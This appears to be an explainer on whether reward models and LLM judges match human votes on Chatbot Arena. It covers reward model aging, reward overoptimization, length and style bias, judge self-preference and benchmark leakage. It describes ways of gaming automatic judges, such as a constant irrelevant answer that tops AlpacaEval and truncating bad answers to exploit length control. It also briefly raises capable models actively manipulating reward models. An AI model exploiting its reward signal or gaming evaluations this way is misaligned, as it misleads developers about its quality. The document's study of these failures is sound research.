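A sharp question separates models whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. One programming problem that only 5 of the 18 models solved was very sharp. A problem that all 18 solved doesn't help identify the best model. For open-ended prompts, DualEval treats p as the chance of a good answer and predicts that the model with the higher p will usually get the higher reward score.

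Adding exam scores to the public reward model improved its poor ranking, but mainly because the exams dominated the combined score. The combination correlated with votes slightly better than exams alone in coding and mathematics, and worse in the third subject. Adding exam scores to Arena's reward model made it match the votes less closely in every subject. Exams measure something that voters only partly reward, so a developer who wants to predict votes should add them only when the reward model is poor.

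Everyday questions had no exams to use instead, and the two reward models' rankings of the 18 models on these questions had a correlation of only 0.25, so they could hardly both have matched human voters. The choice of reward model matters most for prompts like these, which have no correct answer to check.

Arena's reward model reached only about 0.86 here, while AutoEval reached 0.98. The prompts are a more likely cause than a narrow field of models, since the models ranked from 3rd to 197th overall on Arena's text leaderboard. Li, Huang and colleagues used a few hundred prompts per subject, which an LLM judge had selected as the best fit for the subject, while AutoEval samples what people are asking on the live site. AutoEval also keeps people's votes for all the other models, which may also contribute to the gap. Running the same reward model both ways on the same 18 models would show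 how much each difference matters.

LLM judges did worse in another recent test. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared an LLM judge's rankings with Arena's text leaderboard, using each of 12 baseline models in turn as the opponent. Kendall's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54, so 71% to 77% of model pairs were in the same order. If AutoEval's 0.98 is a Spearman correlation, it corresponds to about 94% of pairs. The two tests used different models and prompts, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the scorer. The choice of baseline wasn't the main problem for the LLM judge, because rankings from a single baseline mostly agreed with those from comparing every pair of models.

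*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models also systematically overrate some language models' answers, which distorts rankings. Its method uses the models' Arena scores to correct this. The correction is harder for a newly released model, because there is no live score to check the reward model against.

### Why a frozen reward model should age

A reward model learns what a certain group of people thought of a certain group of models, but both the people and the models change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured these changes in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The average strength of the models in each month's battles rose by 245 points. By the end, 80% of the answers came from models stronger than any on the site at the start. In August 2024, a reward model trained in May 2023 would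 therefore have been scoring mostly answers from models stronger than any it had learned from.

Arena reports the same problem with current models. As they improve, obvious failures become rarer and the differences between answers become subtler, so a reward model that learned to detect bad answers has less information for choosing between them.

Prompts can change quickly too. In August 2025, a popular image generator called nano-banana brought a surge of image requests to the site. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that some visitors asked for images in battles between models that could not produce them, and that the company had to filter out these votes.

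Chen and colleagues tested whether people's preferences had also changed by looking at pairs of models that had stayed the same. These were dated versions that companies promise not to alter and open models with fixed weights. In 1.26 million votes on such pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

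Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It was 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It was 2.30 points a month when the same visitor judged the same pair more than a month apart. Visitors who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better models, although the site identified visitors only by internet address, which several people can share.

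Over about seven months in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change (95% interval −1.9 to 1.9 points), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. People became harder to satisfy, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model just as often as before. A reward model trained on comparisons could therefore keep predicting winners correctly while its scores became a less accurate guide to which answers people find acceptable.

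But an outdated idea of what is acceptable can distort Arena scores. Suppose a model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and every other vote, including "both are bad", counts as half a win for each side. If 70% of votes are decisive, the model leads by 82 points. If that share falls to 56%, a drop about as large as the one in the first seven months of 2024, the lead shrinks to 65 points.

A reward model that had learned the old mix of votes would still put the lead at 82. This matters only because AutoEval uses the reward model to score the new model and recent human votes to score the others on the leaderboard. In this example, a strong new model would come out 17 points too high, and a weak one too low. An error of that size would be enough to reverse the order of many pairs that AutoEval gets right.

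The mix of votes can also change when the platform changes its rules. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into battles partway through, and it began counting votes from those battles on May 12. None of these votes are ties, which would tend to widen the gaps between models. The prompts are also longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena corrects statistically for two new biases in these votes, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

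AutoEval's test began just before this change, so its good results show that a reward model can still perform well after some change in the prompts and the voting system. The change may not have been completely new to the model, because Arena had been collecting such votes for about two months before the training data ended.

The evidence on how reward models age has two large gaps. First, AutoEval's test covers only the first few months after training, and neither Arena nor Li, Huang and colleagues report how accuracy changes with a reward model's age. Second, Chen and colleagues' data end in August 2024, and they measured only how often the stronger model won across all pairs. That average could have stayed the same even if voters had come to prefer shorter answers, because some models would have gained and others lost. A reward model that still favored long answers would then have picked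 the wrong winner more often.

Developers can measure how a reward model ages by freezing it and recording its accuracy on each new month of votes. If accuracy falls, the cause could be new models, new prompts or new tastes. Developers can separate these causes by continuing to show voters some of the same stored pairs of answers. The prompts and answers stay the same, so if the votes on them move away from the reward model's predictions, the voters must have changed. Chen and colleagues found that such drift is largely shared between models. When they estimated it from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for 18 unchanged models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

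## Do reward model benchmarks predict how people rate the models trained with them?

Reward model benchmarks seem to predict how people rate the resulting language models, but only weakly. Developers use reward models to train language models as well as to rank them, and they often choose a reward model by how many stored human preferences it predicts correctly. In one experiment with live votes, more accurate reward models tended to produce language models that people liked better. But the experiment tested only nine reward models, and the other main studies used exams or another model instead of human voters.

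Training a language model is a harder test of a reward model than ranking finished ones. A reward model can rank finished models well as long as its errors cancel out. During training, the language model changes in whatever way raises the reward model's score, so it can learn to exploit errors that would hardly matter on ordinary answers.

### Best-of-n, PPO and DPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score.

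PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes that answer slightly more probable if it scored better than expected. The changed model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats many times. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its original behavior.

DPO (direct preference optimization) works from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. For each pair, the training minimizes

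−log σ(β(c − r))

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's training formula. To get c, divide the new model's probability of writing the chosen answer by the original model's, and take the logarithm. The same calculation for the rejected answer gives r. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior.

Before training, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, c rises to 0.69, r falls to −0.69, and the loss falls to 0.63. People can label the pairs for DPO, but a reward model can label far more of them.

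### PPE's training experiment

Frick and colleagues used DPO to test whether PPE's scores predict how good a reward model is for training. They picked nine popular, general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark of stored answer pairs, and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two exams, MMLU-Pro and MATH.
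2. Have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write 16 answers to each prompt.
3. Have each reward model score all the answers. The top answer becomes the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank becomes the rejected one. All nine reward models use the same random ranks.
4. Train nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs.
5. Put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models, and let visitors compare them without knowing which is which.

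Voting ran for six days in September 2024 and produced 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per trained model. These models differed only in which reward model had labeled their training pairs, so any real difference between their scores must come from that choice.

| Reward model used for training | Stored votes predicted correctly | Spearman's correlation with the human ranking of 20 models | Arena score after training |
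|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

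How much Llama improved depended on the reward model. Training with Athene-RM-70B raised its score by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes against the original. This closed three-quarters of the gap to Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 1228. Training with any of the last four reward models brought no measurable gain.

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the trained models' Arena scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The overall accuracies in the table give a correlation of 0.71, so the 0.77 may come from one category of prompts.

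How well a reward model ranked the 20 existing models was almost uncorrelated with how people rated the model trained with it (the correlation between the last two columns is −0.05). Skywork-Gemma-27B reproduced the human ranking of the existing models best, but people rated the Llama model trained with it near the bottom.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, while rank correlation may suit tasks that rank models. In PPE's DPO training, all 16 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so it doesn't matter whether the reward model favors some models over others. The reward model has to tell similar answers apart, and if it is often wrong about individual answers, many of the training labels will be wrong.

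A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompts also predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues put the accuracies for each category, such as coding or mathematics, on a common scale so that a hard category did not automatically count as a weakness. When they summarized each reward model by its weaker categories, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score rose to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any category during training.

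RewardBench did worse. Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models with lower Arena scores. Range restriction may be part of the reason, since all nine were near the top of RewardBench. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the original benchmark and its successor agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign of such tuning.

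### How much can nine reward models show?

A correlation of 0.77 over nine reward models has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, by the same calculation as for live rankings. The true correlation could be close to perfect or too weak to be of much use to a developer.

Noise in the votes is only a small part of the problem. The Arena scores have intervals of about ±10 points, so the order of the bottom four models, which are within 4 points of each other, is unknown, but the top four are clearly better. Even with this much noise, a perfect benchmark could reach a correlation of about 0.96, so collecting more votes on the same nine models would not help much.

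The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which have the highest accuracies and the highest Arena scores. Without them, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of PPE's nine authors had worked on Athene. The voters didn't know which model was which, so this could not have influenced the votes, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with other reward models.

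Even the contrast between accuracy and rank correlation is uncertain. If both were equally good predictors, a difference as large as the one between 0.71 and −0.05 would occur about 8% of the time with nine reward models. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of measures and prompt categories, and the best result among that many usually overstates how well the combination predicts.

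The second part of PPE takes exam questions with known answers, has one language model answer each question 32 times, and checks whether reward models prefer the correct answers. Accuracy on this task, averaged over five exams, has a correlation of 0.60 with the trained models' Arena scores. For the MATH exam alone, the correlation is 0.75. The data therefore can't show that stored human votes are a better guide than math problems for choosing a reward model.

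### How optimization can make answers worse

Reward overoptimization happens when a developer keeps optimizing a language model for a higher reward model score after the real quality of its answers has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human votes would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

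They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which shows how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and if d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in real quality closely follows

gain from best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gain from PPO = d(α − β ln d)

The number α shows how fast quality rises at first, and β shows how much further optimization hurts. Both can depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks when d reaches α/(2β) and is back where it started when d is twice as large. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gains are:

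| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score rises all the way down this table, so a developer who watches only that score will miss the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

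Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. PPO moved the model much further from the original than best-of-n did for the same gain, but the two methods looked similar at the same reward score. Penalizing drift from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

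More data helps slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds nothing. Raising that limit is expensive, because going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the achievable performance by only about 41%.

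Overoptimization also affects DPO, which uses no separate reward model during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in PPO also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Frick and colleagues reported one Arena score per reward model, so some of their trained models may have passed their peak quality. To find out, a developer would need human votes on several checkpoints from the same training run.

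Collecting new human votes during PPO should help. If a developer pauses several times to train a new reward model on new votes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k for k rounds. They derived this prediction under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. They also warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models that actively manipulate the reward model, which the GPT-3 models in their experiments could not do.

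### Why accuracy on stored pairs can miss the problem

Ordinary noise cannot explain why quality falls. In the bias-and-noise model, a benchmark lead always predicts a real lead, however small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the same rule for a reward model whose errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality. Under that rule, more optimization would improve quality by less than the reward score suggests, but would never reduce it.

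They think the loss comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were usually better in that data, so the reward model learned to favor length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length makes them worse, but the reward model still gives them higher scores.

A stored benchmark can easily miss such errors because it contains few extreme answers. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to the remaining 1%, which are fluent nonsense. Only about 2% of stored pairs contain one of these answers, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 98%. But best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring answer, so it picks nonsense 15% of the time with 16 answers, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. A reward model with 90% accuracy that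 misranks only answers of nearly equal quality would be much safer.

On PPE's exam questions, for example, reward models chose among up to 32 programs written by the same language model, and many chose worse programs as the number of options grew. InternLM2-7B preferred a working program to a faulty one only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Yet it predicted 63.5% of human votes on coding prompts, so scoring it on the stored votes would not have revealed this weakness.

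Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt also affects the results of training. PPO learns from these differences. If a reward model gives a good answer 7.01 and a bad one 7.00, it ranks the pair correctly but gives PPO very little to learn from. PPE's experiment could not detect this problem because the DPO training used only the order of the scores.

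A reward model can also choose the right answer for bad reasons. Some reward models write an explanation before they choose, and *R-Align* (2026) checked these explanations as well as the choices. The reward models' accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the models trained with them, while a score that also required a sound explanation had a correlation of 0.95. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would have made accuracy look like a poor predictor in any case.

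Accuracy may be more useful than these examples suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that reward models with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons gave about equally good results when choosing from 1,000 answers, even if the models differed in size and training data. However, all of their reward models had the same design and learned from the same gold model. Reward models from different companies probably differ more in the kinds of errors they make.

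### Studies without human voters

Three other studies compared reward models' benchmark accuracy with results after optimization, but none had people vote on the optimized models' answers.

| Study | Reward models | Who judged the results | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Human voters | Not tested | 0.77 (DPO, Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Another reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) | 0.61 (PPO, Spearman) |
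| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Mostly exams | 0.87 (Pearson) | Low (PPO) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | LLM judge | 0.26 (Spearman) | 0.37 (PPO, Spearman) |

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each substitute, they measured the improvement from training on its scores as a share of the improvement possible with the gold judge's scores. If training on the gold judge's scores would raise quality by 2 points and training on the substitute's raises it by 1.5, that share is 75%.

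More accurate substitutes generally gave better results, but some with similar accuracy gave very different results. Accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO, probably because best-of-n only picks among the original model's own answers. These correlations may not carry over to real reward models, because the ten substitutes in this study differed only in random labeling errors, while real reward models also differ in their biases.

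Wen and colleagues' most useful result is that the best pairs to store in a benchmark depend on how the reward model is used. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the benchmark paired top answers with average ones. PPO pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to judge good answers correctly. For best-of-n, pairs of average and poor answers worked better. Benchmarks with more answers per prompt were also more predictive, even with the same total number of answers or the same labeling budget.

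How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, whereas best-of-n treats each prompt separately.

RewardBench 2 already gives the reward model more answers to choose from. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on these. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has seen them in training. One category has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another.

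Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the results at 0.87, the most precise estimate in the table (interval about 0.82 to 0.91). But six of the seven benchmarks tested mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills, and only AlpacaEval was about preference. The correlation is good evidence that RewardBench 2 helps developers choose a reward model that improves scores on skill tests, but much weaker evidence about what people like.

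For PPO, RewardBench 2 could only rule out bad reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and training with any decent reward model raised that average to about 60, whether the reward model had scored 50% or 68% on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues reported the best stage of each training run, so their results would not show a later decline from overoptimization.

Some of the reward models that scored highest on RewardBench 2 worked poorly for PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model rather than using the top reward model itself.

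The PPE experiment loosely fits this pattern. Four of the five best reward models were based on Llama, like the model trained with them, while three of the four worst were not. With only nine reward models, this could easily be chance.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions has two good answers, one that meets the user's stated needs and one that ignores them. The best system tested, Gemini 3 Flash, got no more than 76% right in any subject.

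To test whether these scores predict results, Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-n and PPO with a very small language model, and had an LLM judge check the answers against each user's needs. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than those of two earlier personalized benchmarks, and they conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. The data don't support this conclusion, because a random ranking of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

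Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was the least accurate of the six but came second in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues show that each accuracy has a margin of only about 3 percentage points, but that margin reflects the number of questions and doesn't account for the uncertainty from having only six reward models.

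Their raw scores also show that best-of-n and PPO can have opposite effects. The untrained language model had an average score of 0.14. When InternLM2-20B picked the best of 16 answers, the score rose to 0.18, but PPO training with the same reward model lowered it to 0.08. Overoptimization is a likely cause, especially because this training had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

The LLM judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but these pairs were built to have a clear winner. This agreement doesn't show whether people would agree with the judge about a model trained with PPO, whose answers may be strange in ways the benchmark's answers are not.

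A larger version of the PPE experiment would be more informative than another study with an automatic judge. If the correlation were again 0.77, a developer would need 21 reward models to be 95% sure that the true correlation is above 0.5. With as many votes per model as in PPE, the experiment would need about 21,000 votes, which Chatbot Arena would have collected in 11 days at its 2024 rate. Training the 21 language models would probably cost more than collecting the votes.

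## What do style, judge bias and tuning do to the match?

Both people and LLM judges tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. A static benchmark can still match live votes if style affects both equally, but the effects usually differ in size. Developers can correct for much of the difference in length with a regression. Deliberate tuning is harder to correct for, and it can raise live scores as well as automatic ones.

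Suppose model A's long answers add 30 Arena points to its score with voters. If they add the same amount with the judge, the benchmark has no bias. If they add 80 points with the judge, the benchmark overrates A by 50 points and ranks it above a plainer model that voters prefer by 40 points.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with human voters on Chatbot Arena, using 13 features of the answers. Every judge differed clearly from the voters on length, bold type, and how creative and engaging the text was. On most of the other features, including readability and language quality, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. All seven judges differed from the voters in the same direction, so averaging their verdicts would not cancel the error. But the size of the error varied a lot. On length, GPT-4.1 differed from the voters about a quarter as much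 as GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model from the same family.

### Length control on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and in its 2024 version GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge. Its creators at first made no correction for length because people also favored longer answers. But *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

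Changing one sentence in GPT-4 Turbo's instructions was enough to shift its win rate against its own ordinary answers. Asking for as much detail as possible raised the win rate from 50% to 64.3%, while asking for concise answers lowered it to 22.9%. The difference between the two is equivalent to 313 points on Arena's scale, for the same model.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts with a formula for the judge's verdicts:

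P(judge picks the model) = σ(model + length + prompt)

length = φ × tanh(d/s)

Here σ is the function from the reward model formula, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Dubois and colleagues estimate φ, which measures how strongly length affects the judge, separately for each model. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's adds 0.76φ, while an answer two standard deviations longer adds only 0.96φ. The prompt term allows for the baseline being better at some prompts than at others.

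Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the verdicts, set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a model's own term is −0.4, φ is 1, and all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the prompt term, the model's original win rate is σ(0.36), or 59%, and its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

| Model | Average answer length (baseline = 100) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
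|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 66 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best of 16 | 128 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

The largest falls were among open models trained on human preferences, which suggests that some of these models had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

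With length control, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers shrank from 313 points to 68. This makes the scores steadier but doesn't prove that they are closer to human preferences, because nobody asked people to compare the two kinds of answer. The rise in Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models is better evidence, though it is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The live ranking at the time still included any effect of length on voters, so length probably influenced the judge much more than it influenced them.

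Developers could exploit the correction by cutting all of a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and discounts them. Dubois and colleagues used this trick to raise a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the evidence for it is strong, which lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%.

Length still affected the corrected scores in a later test. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used a version of Llama 3 8B that could write to a requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested, a difference of about 54 Arena points. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in quality, since changing an answer's length also changes its content.

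### Style control on Arena

LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (pieces of words) gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates model strengths and style effects together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

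Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena estimates a single one for all models. Two models that write equally long answers therefore lose the same number of points, even if one pads its answers and the other shows useful working. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, and suggest randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality. Without that separation, if an answer wins because it sets out each step of a calculation, the regression may attribute the win to its length.

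The regression also can't remove the effect of a feature it doesn't include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

### Should a score include style?

People often want clear headings and a full explanation, so a developer who wants to predict votes should include the effect of style, while one who reads votes as evidence of accuracy should try to remove it. *Style Outweighs Substance* supports the second approach for automatic judges, since it found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. That is a reason not to treat a judge's score as a general measure of quality, but such a judge could still predict votes well.

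*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes another solution, which is to state a length limit in the benchmark's prompts. Many prompts don't make clear how long the answer should be. With a stated limit, an overlong answer breaks an instruction, and the judge doesn't have to infer what length the user wanted. But this makes the benchmark's prompts less like live ones, unless live users set limits too.

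Setting the length effect to zero removes too much when the goal is to predict ordinary votes. In the example of model A, the judge added 80 points for length and voters added 30, so setting the judge's effect to zero leaves the benchmark 30 points too low. A developer with some human votes can estimate the voters' length effect and use it in place of the judge's, which removes only the excess 50 points. Zero is the right setting when the target is a live ranking that also has style control. That may be why Arena-Hard reversed only half as many pairs of models once Li, Chiang and colleagues applied style control to both the benchmark and the live ranking.

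### Judges that favor their own answers

An LLM judge may also favor its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, always compared with GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column converts the win rates into Arena points.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | Claude's lead over Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 58 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 116 points |
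| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 14 points |

Claude's lead was twice as large when Claude was the judge as when GPT-4 Turbo was, and Mistral's verdicts removed most of it. Yet all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral rated GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The bias didn't change the ranking because the models were far apart. If they had been closely matched, a shift of 50 points would often have decided the order. The test is small and all the judges date from 2024, so a developer should repeat it with any current judge. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company that has no model in the comparison.

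A judge's preference for the first or second answer is easier to deal with. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, while Arena-Hard and an earlier LMSYS benchmark have the judge compare each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts and is unbiased on the rest. A model that would win 60% of the time without this bias will win 58% when the judge sees both orders (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%). Its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 56, but the bias doesn't favor either model.

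### Leaked prompts and empty answers

LMSYS published Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Open-ended prompts have no answer key to memorize, but a developer can tune a model on them until its answers score well with the judge.

Live prompts repeat too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to the AI company Cohere, where several of them work. On average, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January and 9% in nearly the same form. If 9% of a month's votes were on familiar prompts, and training on those prompts raised a model's win rate on them by 10 percentage points, its overall win rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Arena points. That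 would matter only between closely ranked models.

Training on similar data can have a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU (exam) |
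|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena correctly objects that no people voted in this experiment, so it can't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. But that doesn't help anyone relying on Arena-Hard. The trained copies may have become more appealing to people, or they may have learned habits that only the judge rewards, and it would have taken a live test of the three copies to find out.

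An automatic judge can also give high scores to an answer that no person would vote for. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which were top-ranked results at the time. Length control did not prevent this, and keeping the prompts secret would not either, because Zheng and colleagues designed the answer without seeing them.

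This mainly threatens public leaderboards that accept outside answers. A developer testing its own models would notice the problem after reading two or three answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that a cheater could make the answers harder to spot, and call for benchmarks to add defenses.

### Llama 4

Voters would reject a constant answer, but developers can also tune a model to voters' tastes. When Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it claimed an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (launch announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

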